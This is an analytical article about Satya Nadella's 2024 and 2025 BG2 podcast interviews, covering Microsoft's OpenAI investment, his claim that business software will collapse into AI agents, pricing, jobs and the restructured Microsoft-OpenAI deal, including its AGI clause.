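# Satya Nadella's interviews with Brad Gerstner on the BG2 podcast

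## The two interviews and their setting

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has given two long interviews to BG2, a podcast about technology and investing. The first came out on 12 December 2024 and the second on 31 October 2025. Both are mostly about artificial intelligence: Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT; the data centres Microsoft was building to run AI; and what AI would do to the business software that Microsoft and its rivals sell. The first caused what one of the hosts later called "a bit of a stir", because Nadella predicted that business applications would collapse into AI agents. The second came out three days after Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms for their partnership.

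A few terms come up throughout. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over several steps, instead of only answering a question. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent and use over the internet, usually at a price per user. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Compute is the processing capacity for training and running AI models.

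### BG2, its hosts and its guest

The show's two hosts, Brad Gerstner and Bill Gurley, share the initials B. G. Gerstner is the founder and chief executive of Altimeter Capital, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in technology companies and had over $10 billion under management, according to the Hoover Institution (2024). Gurley worked on Wall Street for years before his career as a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, according to Farnam Street's *Mental Models That Change How You Think*. The show began as a fortnightly conversation between the two, sometimes with a chief executive as guest. Its first episode, available in A Letter Day's *Letter #151* (2024), already dealt with related-party transactions, meaning business between companies that have some other tie, such as one owning part of the other. Microsoft and OpenAI are an obvious case, since Microsoft invested in OpenAI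 and OpenAI bought cloud services from Microsoft.

Nadella joined Microsoft in 1992 from Sun Microsystems. He took over its online business in 2007, launched the Bing search engine in 2009, moved to the server business and the Azure cloud service in 2011, and became chief executive in 2014. Gerstner opened the 2024 interview by noting that Azure's annual revenue had since grown from $1 billion to $66 billion and Microsoft's share price had risen nearly tenfold, according to Wallstreetcn's *Microsoft CEO Nadella's latest 20,000-word insight* (2024).

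That conversation lasted 84 minutes, and both hosts asked questions. It covered Microsoft's culture, competition in AI, the future of search, capital spending and the relationship with OpenAI, and ended with open-source models and AI safety. Gurley prompted the collapse claim by asking whether products designed around AI from the start might make a tool like Excel unnecessary.

The second interview, BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special*, lasted 74 minutes, and Gerstner hosted it alone. Gurley had explained in an episode two weeks earlier that he was stepping back to write a book, according to the show notes on BG2Pod. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined for about the first 32 minutes. With both men present, Gerstner covered the new deal, AGI, OpenAI's spending on compute, a possible stock-market listing, state regulation of AI and hopes for 2026.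 After Altman left, he asked Nadella about the history of the investment, Azure's growth, the fate of SaaS, the economics of search, jobs at Microsoft and American manufacturing. They spoke the day after Microsoft reported its quarterly results, so much of the talk is about figures investors had just seen.

Nadella had not returned to BG2 by mid-October 2026. BG2Pod's episode list has only four further episodes up to 15 October, the date of a long conversation with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Nadella gave interviews to other shows in 2026, including a joint episode of two technology podcasts, which Microsoft promoted in *Watch Satya Nadella on a No Priors x Latent Space crossover special* (2026).

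### Microsoft's bet on OpenAI

Nadella told the story of the OpenAI investment in both interviews, and the two versions fit together well enough to read as one.

In 2024 Nadella conceded that Microsoft, despite years of AI research, had missed a chance by not raising its spending early on as Google did, and he regretted Google's purchase of the AI laboratory DeepMind. His own interest was in language. The first AI project he concentrated on was Skype Translator, where training a model on one pair of languages also improved its results on another pair, an effect called transfer learning. He also had in mind WinFS, an old Microsoft project that tried to organise all information by writing a formal schema for every kind of thing, and failed because nobody could write that many schemas. Nadella thought language might be a way to organise information instead, as it seems to be for people.

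OpenAI came to Microsoft in 2016 for help with its computing bills. When Nadella first met Altman and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, they mainly wanted Azure credits. Nadella thinks Azure was OpenAI's first sponsor. At the time, OpenAI was working on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and applying it to the video game Dota 2. Video games were outside Microsoft's main business, but Nadella says the fit became clear in 2019, when Altman started talking about text, transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) and scaling laws.

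Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves as its developers add compute, data and size. Nadella remembered first encountering the idea in a memo by Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, then both at OpenAI. In the 2025 interview he loosely described intelligence as growing with the logarithm of compute. Taken literally, this means that each equal gain in ability multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. A laboratory that believes this will eventually need a partner with a very large cloud, which helps explain why OpenAI wanted the partnership as much as Microsoft did.

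Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Gerstner asked whether this had been an easy decision in the boardroom. Nadella said it was "a no brainer" given the company's long interest in language. But he was also asking the board to give a billion dollars to a nonprofit with a "crazy structure" that Microsoft did not really understand, and there was a debate. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, was sceptical, "rightfully so" in Nadella's view.

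On another show, TBPN, Nadella recalled Gates telling him that he was going to burn the billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*). He also said there that it had not been hard to convince people the area was important. So people probably objected to OpenAI's unusual legal form and the odds of getting the money back much more than to AI itself. Gates changed his mind when he saw a demonstration of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He called it the best demo since one Charles Simonyi had given him at Xerox PARC, the research centre where much of modern personal computing began.

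Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had also started out a doubter. Nadella said that people with a computer science education expected a clever algorithm to crack the problem, so simply adding compute went against their instincts. Scott's change of mind was one of the main things that drove the decision. Nadella said he always watches for sceptics who change their opinion, because he wants to know why. That is sensible, since people usually have a reason for giving up a view. But the habit looks better in this story because Scott turned out to be right, and Nadella gave no example of a convert who was wrong.

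Microsoft made most of its investment in OpenAI after a product worked. The first billion dollars, which Microsoft could afford to lose, had gone to an unproven idea. GitHub Copilot is a Microsoft tool that suggests code while a programmer types, and its early versions ran on Codex, an OpenAI model. Seeing those suggestions work made Nadella feel that he could "go from one to 10", meaning from one billion dollars to ten. He called the first billion controversial and the second step "the big call". In 2024 he had also given Copilot as the reason for investing more. In October 2025 he put the total at roughly $13.5 billion.

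Microsoft staked compute as well as cash. Nadella told the story again to a Stanford class in 2026, and according to 许's Chinese-language report, *微软CEO纳德拉：AI时代护城河不在模型，而在公司独有的学习回路*, he said the core bet was concentrating very scarce compute on a single project. He had made a similar point to Gerstner and Gurley in 2024, when he said it made no sense for Microsoft to train a second large model alongside OpenAI's. The Stanford version also matches the BG2 ones on language and scaling laws. This is some evidence that he hasn't adjusted the story to suit each audience, though he is recalling a decision that made his company a great deal of money.

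### The Google of its era, and a two-year lead

By the end of 2024, Nadella saw OpenAI as "in some sense the Google, Microsoft, or Meta of this era", a remark to the hosts that The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella sees OpenAI as the "Google, Microsoft, or Meta"* quotes in English. He made it while discussing competition. Gurley had suggested that, unlike in earlier shifts, every large company was alert to this one, and Nadella agreed. He expected intense competition with several winners in both cloud infrastructure and models, and he counted OpenAI as an eighth large company beside the seven that already dominated the stock market.

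Gerstner brought the remark up again a year later, in a stronger form. In his retelling, every technological shift creates a new Google, and Nadella had said that the Google of this one was already known. This left out the original "in some sense" and the mention of several winners, but Nadella did not correct him.

His other much-repeated remark was that Microsoft and OpenAI had enjoyed "two years of runway pretty much uncontested", and he doubted that anyone would get such a lead again. The two years run from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Whether rivals were absent for all of that time depends on the measure, and Nadella judged by popular products. He listed ChatGPT, Microsoft's own Copilot assistants and the paid access to OpenAI's models that Azure sells, and challenged the hosts to name ten AI applications with more than five million daily users. He acknowledged that Google's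 Gemini had surprised him. The lead also brought Azure the business of Shopify, Stripe and Spotify, which had used Amazon's or Google's clouds, as The Decoder noted.

Elsewhere in the interview, Nadella explained why such a lead should not recur, citing the winner's curse in training models. Once a company has shown that something is possible, others can copy the ability at lower cost, for instance by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of the expensive one. The same reasoning implies that the lead he was describing would not last either, and it didn't. According to 卜's *微软CEO深度访谈*, he told the analyst Ben Thompson in June 2026 that Microsoft was competing with companies whose names he had not heard in 2018. In a note to that conversation, Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Thompson added that he could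 find no documentation for running Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent product, on any models except those of Anthropic, an OpenAI rival. Nadella's prediction that such a lead will never happen again will take longer to judge.

### The interviews as evidence

Gerstner has a financial interest in what he was asking about. In 2024, Nadella referred to him as a fellow investor in OpenAI. In 2025, when Gerstner asked how OpenAI could pay for the compute it had promised to buy, Altman offered to find a buyer for his shares. After Altman left, Gerstner told Nadella that "we're certainly a buyer, not a seller". Nobody mentioned the size of the holding. In its standard disclaimer in the BG2Pod show notes, Altimeter acknowledges that some of its funds own stakes in companies under discussion and that the firm may trade in others.

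Gerstner is also a friendly host, who congratulated both guests on the deal and ended by telling Nadella "we're big fans". To his credit, he asked the question about OpenAI's finances that critics were asking that week, but he seldom followed up. Gurley's absence may have been part of the reason. Earlier that month the two hosts had devoted part of an episode to circular revenue in AI, including the cloud credits that Microsoft gave OpenAI. Gerstner raised the subject with Nadella and mentioned Gurley, but he accepted the answer and moved on to software.

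The guests had more at stake than the host. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, sold it compute and built its own products on OpenAI's models. Altman had enormous bills ahead and needed investors to stay confident. Nadella said, as "both a partner and an investor", that OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen from it, and the praise should be read with those interests in mind. His account of Microsoft's strategy deserves more weight because he sets that strategy. So do the admissions that were unflattering to Microsoft, such as the regret over DeepMind or the complaint that he had chips but nowhere with power to plug them in.

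There is also the matter of who said what, and in which words. The full text of the 2025 interview is the work of Whisper, a speech-recognition program from OpenAI, and it has no speaker labels. Often the speakers address one another by name, and after Altman's exit only two voices remain, so most remarks have a clear owner. In the first half some short replies could belong to either guest. The program also mishears. The Manhattan Project appears as the "Manhattan Bitcoin project", and OpenAI's commitments to Nvidia appear in millions of dollars where the total of $1.4 trillion makes sense only with billions. (That last slip may have been Gerstner's own.)

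The full text of the 2024 interview, from Wallstreetcn, was translated from English into Chinese and back, so it is a fair guide to the order of topics and the gist of each answer but a poor one to phrasing. The 2025 episode replays a short clip of Nadella's most famous answer from that interview. In the clip, he says business applications "will all collapse", which the retranslated text softens to a kind of consolidation.

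## Will business applications collapse into AI agents?

Nadella made the collapse remark in reply to a fairly pointed question. Before asking about Excel, Gurley had brought up Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, who liked to compare Microsoft's Copilot to Clippy, the animated paperclip that used to interrupt people in Microsoft Office. Gurley also asked whether AI would do away with customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores a company's customer and sales records and is Salesforce's main business.

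Nadella replied that "the notion that business applications exist" is "probably where they'll all collapse" in the agent era, according to the English text in Windows Central's *Hey, why do I need Excel?* His reasons form a short argument:

1. A business application is a database with business logic on top. The database only has to create, read, update and delete records, which programmers shorten to CRUD. The business logic is the set of rules that decide what may happen to those records and when.
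2. The business logic will move out of the applications and into AI agents. Nadella called this layer the AI tier, and later the agent tier.
3. The agents will update many databases, whichever vendor's product each one belongs to.
4. Once the logic is in the agents, customers will start replacing the databases underneath.

He offered all this as a description of what Microsoft was doing and planning with its own products. Outlook Business' *Satya Nadella Reveals ‘How AI Agents Will Disrupt SaaS Models’* reports that he planned to aggressively collapse the back ends of Dynamics, Microsoft's line of applications for sales, finance and supply chains. Windows Central's text quotes him as saying "our own dynamics", but he almost certainly meant the product, which Wallstreetcn's version also names. Dynamics already had 10 to 15 agents for jobs such as writing to suppliers, updating databases and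 adjusting inventory.

### A disputed invoice

Suppose a customer complains that a $12,000 invoice is too high because a salesperson promised a 10% discount. Today a clerk opens the invoice in the finance system and marks it as disputed. She can't see the sales system, so she emails the salesperson, who looks up the quote and confirms the discount. The clerk enters a credit of $1,200. A rule in the finance system holds any credit above $1,000 until a manager approves it. The manager approves, the system posts the credit to the ledger, and the clerk writes to the customer.

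With an agent, the customer's email starts the whole process. The agent finds the invoice in one database and the quote in the other, compares them, checks the company's policy on credits and asks the manager for approval. It then records the credit, adds a note to the sales record and drafts the reply. Nobody opens either application. When the sales software comes up for renewal, the company may question paying a fee for each user when the software now serves as a place to store quotes.

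Most of what the agent took over in this example was two people emailing each other, which was never part of the software. Only the $1,000 limit is business logic in Nadella's sense. He made a related point in Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (June 2026), saying that a lot of human effort goes into "glue work" that long-running agents could take on. Agents could therefore do a great deal of office work while the business rules stay in the applications.

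### How the answer became "SaaS is dead"

Nadella did not say that SaaS is dead. The early coverage was fairly careful. Fisher (2024), in *Microsoft CEO*, wrote that the notion of business applications "could" collapse. A Reddit post that Windows Central reproduced was less careful. It ended "RIP to all software related jobs", and it put "Hey, why do I need Excel?" before the line about applications collapsing. In the interview, the Excel question came after that line and led into a defence of Excel.

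Nadella did help spread the slogan. In *The Age of the Agent*, a 2025 interview with Forward Future, he said that "the application layer is going to collapse down into agents", this time without a "probably". Baumann (2025), in *Microsoft CEO just killed 99% of SaaS companies*, called this the industry's obituary. When Ben Thompson of Stratechery asked him in June 2026 whether software was dead, Nadella said it was alive and blamed the idea of its death on how vendors had built and priced their products.

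Some of Nadella's rivals found the argument useful. Bill McDermott, chief executive of the workflow software company ServiceNow, took it up at his 2025 customer conference and predicted the "collapse of the 20th century software industrial complex". Cloud Wars took him to mean applications that are 15 to 25 years old, so he was using Nadella's argument against older software companies. Another Cloud Wars column argued that Nadella mainly wanted to present Microsoft as the leader in agents, but that his remark would help Salesforce more than Microsoft over the following three to six months because Benioff promoted agents so relentlessly.

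### What an agent would have to take over

The $1,000 limit is a problem for the claim that business logic will move into agents. A rule in ordinary code gives the same answer every time. A language model picks its output from probabilities, so it might treat two identical credits differently, which no finance department could accept. The obvious remedy is to keep the rule in code and have the agent call it. Nadella seems to agree, since Forward Future's *Satya Nadella on the Future of AI Agents* reports him describing systems that combine deterministic code with stochastic models, inside guardrails and with traceable steps. But then the rule has moved out of one application to a place where any agent can use it, not into the agent itself. That smaller change is still worth having. Microsoft argues that companies now write such rules into each tool separately and have to keep rewriting them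 as their needs change.

Permissions are harder. The clerk couldn't see the sales system, perhaps for good reason, but an agent needs access to both systems to settle the dispute, and somebody has to decide whose permissions it uses. Nadella told Gurley in 2024 that the data in Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, belongs to the customer. The customer and its IT department would therefore have to agree before any agent could act on it. Describing business software as a "CRUD database" omits this sort of control, which is a large part of what companies pay for.

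An auditor will also want to know who granted the credit. In 2026 Nadella looked forward to agents that would work through the night with his identity and authority, and imagined having to ask afterwards, "Did I do this work?" Microsoft sells products for this. He told Stratechery that anyone with a new agent immediately has to secure it, monitor it and find a sandbox (a sealed-off space) to run it in, and that without a bundle customers would have to find these things one by one. Duprey (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents*, describes the company's next step as a ledger that could settle who is to blame or who pays. So the need for audit trails and permissions probably won't keep companies from using agents, but it makes agents more expensive, and much of the extra money will go to software vendors.

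Nadella himself gave a good reason to doubt that agents will have unrestricted access to databases. Earlier in the 2024 conversation, he explained that companies already buy licences for connectors, the programs through which other software reaches the data in a system such as SAP, which many large firms use for finance and supply chains. He expected vendors to sell similar licences for the interfaces through which agents would reach their data. Microsoft's Copilot had connectors to Adobe, SAP and Dynamics. An agent may be able to work with any database, but the vendor can still charge for access, or charge enough to favour its own agent.

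Agents might even make the old applications more valuable by letting more people use the data stored in them. Nadella said that Microsoft licensed many SaaS products that hardly any of its staff used, while a few people entered the data. Anyone meeting Gurley could ask an agent which companies Benchmark had invested in and get an answer drawn from the CRM and the web.

The weakest part of Nadella's 2024 argument was the claim that customers will replace the databases, and he has in effect withdrawn it. To move its finance records, a company has to match every field to a new structure, carry over years of history and run both systems side by side until the totals agree. Agents should make this cheaper, but the company also needs a reason to move, and accounts look much the same in any system. By June 2026 Nadella was calling the data model under SaaS applications "super good" and asking why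 anyone would reinvent it. "My general ledger better be a general ledger," he said. He also wanted to keep the business logic that people had built into Power BI, Microsoft's dashboard product. Microsoft now describes the CRM as the "authoritative store" behind the agent.

Customers could also drop a vendor and have coding agents build a replacement. One of the Latent Space hosts had seen teams try this in a state of "agent euphoria", and expected some to return to their vendors in six to nine months. Nadella's test was whether building and maintaining your own software would cost more than buying it. Maintenance includes fixing the security holes that AI will find. He thought it would take a full budget cycle to see how this turns out.

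### Excel, and what Microsoft sells

Nadella was gentler about Excel. He said that combining it with the programming language Python was like combining GitHub with Copilot, because the AI could plan an analysis and then carry it out in the spreadsheet, as a data analyst would. He conceded that an AI might one day generate all of Excel, and that there would be disruption.

Nadella's defence of Excel is reasonable, because Excel has very little business logic until a user adds some, so it was never a CRUD database with rules on top. But an agent can also use a CRM or a finance system as a tool, and he didn't extend the defence to those. Microsoft sells Excel and Dynamics, as well as Copilot, which he described as the "organizing layer" for everyone's agents. If business logic moves out of SAP and Salesforce into Copilot, Microsoft gains customers' attention and probably their money. If it moves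 out of Dynamics, it only moves from one Microsoft product to another. Nadella therefore had little to lose by arguing that business applications would collapse into agents, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The 2025 version

Gerstner played the old clip in October 2025, then noted that public software companies were trading at about 5.2 times forward revenue (the revenue they expected over the next year), against a ten-year average of seven. That was a discount of roughly a quarter, even though the overall stock market was at record highs. Investors were clearly worried, but they wouldn't have paid five times a year's revenue for companies they thought were about to disappear.

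In the second BG2 interview, Nadella told Gerstner that his point had been about architecture. He said SaaS companies had built the data, logic and user interface as one tightly coupled product, and that AI requires separating them and replacing the logic tier with an agent tier. This narrows his 2024 claim rather than just clarifying it, because he said then that people would start replacing the back ends, and he didn't mention that in the second interview. His new account allows for a SaaS company that opens up its data and charges agents to use it.

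Microsoft has since done this to its own product. Work IQ gives agents access to the database under Microsoft 365, which previously only Microsoft's own applications could use. Nadella told Latent Space that he could now ask an agent in GitHub to read the transcripts of last week's design meetings and propose changes to the code.

He also told Gerstner that a vendor with high revenue per user and low usage has "a little bit of a problem". If a company pays $150 a month for each of 100 employees to update a sales record now and then, an agent could do the updating and the company could cancel most of the accounts. Microsoft 365, by contrast, earns little from each user, but people use it all day and fill it with documents, emails and chats, which agents then search for context.

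The rule has an awkward exception. Only a few people in a company open the general ledger, and the software can be expensive, yet Nadella later said this was the system he wanted to keep. Usage is a poor guide to how badly a company needs something. The rule also makes Microsoft look good, though less so every year. In the same answer, Nadella boasted that Microsoft 365 Copilot cost more than anything else the company sold in that line. By mid-2026 Microsoft had a bundle called E7, which Thompson pointed out was about double the price of what came before. Thompson suspected that Microsoft was raising revenue per user to make up for a long-term decline in the number of users. Nadella answered that customers need a fixed price per person to plan their budgets.

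### Who gets the money

Gerstner then suggested that if software has to produce a fresh answer every time, more of the value might go to chip makers and model developers, and less to applications. He asked Nadella to explain why that might be wrong.

Nadella answered that there are two separate jobs. One is the "token factory", which produces tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Doing this cheaply takes chips, data centres and software that keeps them fully used. He thinks this is the work of a hyperscaler, a company that runs cloud data centres on the largest scale. The other job is the "agent factory", which turns tokens into something a business wants at the lowest cost. His example was the automatic mode in GitHub Copilot, which picks a model for each request based on feedback from earlier ones. Since every use of a model costs money, an application that chooses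 well can be worth its cost.

At its 2026 developer conference, Microsoft demonstrated the idea with an agent for the food company Land O'Lakes. According to Nadella, Microsoft's engineers recorded how a large model did the work, then used the recordings to train a model with only five billion parameters, which did at least as well. This supports his argument about cost, but it is less clear that SaaS companies will capture the saving, since a cloud provider or a model developer can offer the same service, as Microsoft was doing.

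He said of pricing that "agents are the new seats". A seat is one user's subscription, and if agents do the work, vendors can charge for agents instead of people. By 2026 he had settled on a mixture, in which customers keep paying per user, with some usage included, and pay extra for anything beyond that. Microsoft had learned this from GitHub Copilot, which was priced for programmers who typed and waited for suggestions, before anyone ran thousands of agents all day. He was less keen on charging by results, saying that customers love the idea until they get a result and have to pay a royalty on it.

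The switch to usage pricing was well under way by the autumn. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that in the quarter to 30 September 2026, the number of Copilot customers using credits under usage-based billing grew by more than 75%, and credit consumption from agent features on GitHub more than doubled. Both growth rates lack a stated base, so they show the direction of the change better than its size. The same caution applies to the 50 million agents in Duprey's headline. Duprey also cites the research firm Gartner's warning that companies will scrap many AI projects because their value is unclear.

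Microsoft's revenue shows no sign of a collapse in its own applications. Revenue from Microsoft 365 for businesses rose 17% in that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026) reports that the company's industry solutions cloud grew 10%, but doesn't list Dynamics separately. Azure grew 48%. Some of that growth is OpenAI's spending, but it fits Gerstner's suspicion that infrastructure would gain more than applications. Nadella had told Stratechery in June that infrastructure was getting close to earning Microsoft more margin in dollars than its high-margin businesses did. Microsoft is unusually well protected, though, and a smaller vendor with an expensive product that people seldom open could be doing much worse.

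### Jobs at Microsoft

Nadella's views on jobs have changed more than his views on software. In 2024 he compared AI to lean manufacturing, the practice of steadily cutting waste from a factory, and expected AI to lower Microsoft's labour costs while each person produced more. His clearest example was customer service, on which the company spent about $4 billion. In 2025 Gerstner noted that Microsoft's headcount had stayed at around 225,000 for a year, and asked how many more people it would need if revenue doubled. Nadella said that headcount would grow, but with "a lot more leverage" than before AI. The two answers are compatible if revenue grows fast enough for labour costs to fall as a share of it.

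Nadella illustrated this with a story about the manager who runs Microsoft's network operations. She deals with some 400 fibre operators around the world and told him she could never hire enough people to handle all the repairs, so she built agents to do it. When he told the story again in June 2026, there were more than 500 operators, the agent system was called Miles, and the team said it needed tokens, not headcount. In the first version, agents did work that nobody was available to do, but the second is closer to a choice between agents and new staff.

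Nadella is optimistic about programmers because every organisation has a backlog of software it wants but hasn't built. The backlog protects jobs only if demand for software grows faster than each engineer's output, and he gave no figures for either. He had also just told Gerstner that coding tools were becoming "more a substitute for wages", which is why GitHub could grow so quickly.

The evidence so far suggests flat employment. Stellar Moments' *Satya Nadella on AI's Business Revolution* (2026), a summary of Nadella's interview in Davos that January, reports that Microsoft added $90 billion in revenue over four years with no net new employees. AI can't explain all of this, because the four years began before ChatGPT existed, and Gerstner thought much of the restraint was ordinary trimming after the pandemic. Nadella told him in October 2025 that employees would need "the next year or so"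 to relearn how they work, and that headcount growth would follow. On that timetable, Microsoft's headcount should start growing again in late 2026 or 2027.

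## The restructured OpenAI deal, AGI and regulation

Nadella's plans for agents relied heavily on OpenAI's models, and the terms on which Microsoft could use those models changed two days before he and Gerstner recorded the second interview. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI reorganised itself so that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose. The corporation can raise money from investors, and the Foundation owns a large block of its shares, so the Foundation gains if the corporation does well.

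Microsoft supported the change and ended up with about 27% of the corporation, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025). This implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion. Microsoft would have had 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, which diluted older holdings.

Nadella said Microsoft had invested $13.5 billion, which made its stake worth ten times that on paper. He may have rounded up, since Game Industry Library (2026), summarising one of Microsoft's quarterly filings, gives a commitment of $13 billion, of which Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion by the end of 2025. Nadella said Microsoft didn't plan to sell its stake, and Altman hoped it would one day be worth a trillion dollars.

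Gerstner said Microsoft had just taken about $4 billion of OpenAI's losses into its quarterly accounts, and wondered whether shareholders saw only the losses. Nadella's "common sense" answer was that a company that has invested $13.5 billion can't lose more than that. That is true of the shares, but Microsoft is also OpenAI's supplier, and OpenAI owed it $6 billion, according to CentrumXP, which drew on Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026.

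OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it offer to supply any new compute before OpenAI went to a rival. The annual report shows $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the figure for the following quarter, to 30 September 2026, was $10 billion, or about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. At that quarterly rate, OpenAI would need a little over six years to spend $250 billion. It would probably need longer, because the annual figure included the revenue share as well as Azure services, and the quarterly figure presumably does too.

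### Stateless APIs and a "free" model

Nadella told Gerstner that, apart from the shares, "the real strategic thing" was that OpenAI would sell its stateless API only on Azure. A stateless API gives a program access to a model that keeps no memory between requests, so the customer has to store the data. For example, if an insurer builds an assistant for its claims staff, its software has to send the model the claim file and the conversation so far with every question, and the insurer has to keep both in a database. If the model is only on Azure, the insurer will probably rent the database and servers there too, so Microsoft earns money on those as well as on the model.

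The exclusivity had limits. OpenAI could use any cloud for products other than APIs, and for API access sold to American national security customers. Altman promised "lots of products, lots of places".

Gerstner said the exclusivity would end in 2032, or earlier if AGI arrived, while Altman said 2030. The announcement gives neither year for Azure's exclusivity, which lasts until AGI. Both men may have been thinking of other clauses. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products ran through 2032, and its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, ran until 2030 or AGI, whichever came first. But Altman had presumably seen the full contract, so it may contain a 2030 limit that the companies left out of the announcement.

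Nadella was referring to the rights to models and products when he said the deal was "kind of like having a frontier model for free". For seven years Microsoft could put OpenAI's best models into GitHub, Microsoft 365 and its consumer Copilot without paying royalties, and train them further on its own data. A rival software company would have to pay a model developer for every token, or train a model itself.

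The model isn't entirely "free," though. Microsoft had spent more than $11 billion to get these rights, and it still has to pay for chips and power whenever somebody uses the model. It also paid OpenAI a share of some of its own revenue until the companies ended that arrangement in 2026. They didn't specify which revenue Microsoft shared, but if it was only what Azure earned from reselling OpenAI's models, Nadella's point about Microsoft's own products still holds.

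OpenAI's payments to Microsoft got much more attention. Gerstner assumed, for the sake of argument, that OpenAI pays Microsoft 15% of its revenue, which would be $3 billion on revenue of $20 billion. Nadella confirmed that there was a revenue share, but not the rate, and he didn't know whether Microsoft counted the money as Azure revenue. The companies didn't give the rate in their announcements either. At 20%, the payment on the same revenue would be $4 billion.

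### What a finding of AGI would have changed

Under the earlier contract, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft worried that it would do so too soon, according to Fortune (2025). The October deal required an independent expert panel to verify any such declaration. The table compares what would have happened if the panel had confirmed AGI with the terms the two companies agreed to six months later.

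| Term | If the panel had verified AGI | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| API sold only on Azure | Ends | Over; OpenAI can use any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Ends | Runs through 2030 with or without AGI, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Continue through 2032, but not exclusively | Continue through 2032, but not exclusively |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | End | Not mentioned in the announcement |
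| Microsoft's shares in OpenAI | No change | No change |

A verdict of AGI would thus have been good for OpenAI and mostly bad for Microsoft. In Gerstner's example, OpenAI would keep the $3 billion a year it had been paying Microsoft. Microsoft would lose that money, but its 27% stake in OpenAI would rise in value by about $0.8 billion, leaving it $2.2 billion worse off. It would also lose Azure's exclusivity. However, once OpenAI declared AGI, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI itself without having to keep its models below certain compute thresholds.

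The panel stopped OpenAI from deciding alone whether AGI had been reached, but the announcement left out who the members would be and how they would recognise AGI. Gerstner understood that the two companies would choose the members, who would have to decide fairly quickly. He called the panel a "jury" and asked whether Altman and Nadella worried about having to convene it over the next two or three years.

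Neither Altman nor Nadella gave Gerstner a date or a probability. The first reply, almost certainly Altman's, was that it was good to have a process, the technology would take "several surprising twists and turns", and the companies would remain good partners. Nadella called this well said and added that models would keep improving and that the real goal was to get them to people and organisations.

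Gerstner had reminded Nadella of saying on the 29 October earnings call that nobody was close to AGI and that he didn't expect it soon. Nadella had also talked about "jagged" intelligence, meaning that a model can be brilliant at one task and poor at another that people find easy. He didn't object to this summary of his views. Gerstner thought Altman sounded more bullish. Nadella thus expected AGI later than Altman did, and each man's view suited his company, since a finding of AGI would hurt Microsoft and help OpenAI. Both may well have been sincere, but these interests help explain why they wanted outsiders to decide.

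Altman then said that if OpenAI had superintelligence tomorrow, it would still want Microsoft's help getting the product to people. That is believable, since Microsoft has customers in nearly every large company. But OpenAI could want the help and still prefer to get it without exclusivity or a revenue share, so the remark does little to remove the conflict.

Altman was too cautious about how soon AI would make significant scientific discoveries. He hoped that it would make "very small scientific discoveries in 2026" and bigger ones in later years. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by its own models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also implies two other central conjectures in the same field.

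A panel might have had trouble deciding whether a result like this showed AGI. Altman had told Gerstner that AI that adds to human knowledge is superintelligence "in some sense". But Fortune gives OpenAI's public definition of AGI as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, and a proof about waves is weak evidence of that. By October 2026, very little money depended on whether such a result counted as AGI.

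### The amendment of April 2026

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced new terms in identically worded posts. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud. Azure is still its primary cloud and gets new products first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. The revenue share continues at the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to an undisclosed total cap. Directions on Microsoft (2026) and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone. The announcement doesn't mention the expert panel, which has no obvious role left except perhaps one related to the research rights.

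The amendment seems to settle the AGI question in advance. OpenAI got the freedom that a favourable verdict would have brought, without having to prove it had reached AGI. Microsoft got a revenue share that OpenAI can't end by declaring AGI, and no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

Amazon had a part in this, having planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal with its cloud business. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but never went to court, according to Directions on Microsoft. The exclusivity ended six months after Nadella called it strategic. The rest of the relationship has held up better. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026), from the end of October, still lists the $250 billion of Azure purchases and describes the partnership as less exclusive than before.

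### Microsoft's own models

In the 2024 interview, Nadella argued against training a second large model alongside OpenAI's, because Microsoft already owned rights to the results of OpenAI's training. He said Microsoft could put its own effort into the work after pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Microsoft would still continue some pre-training, he said.

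In May 2024, seven months before the interview, Holmes reported in *Meet MAI-1* that Microsoft was already training an in-house model large enough to compete with the best from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, was in charge of it. Fortune (2024) took the report as a sign that Microsoft was hedging its bets.

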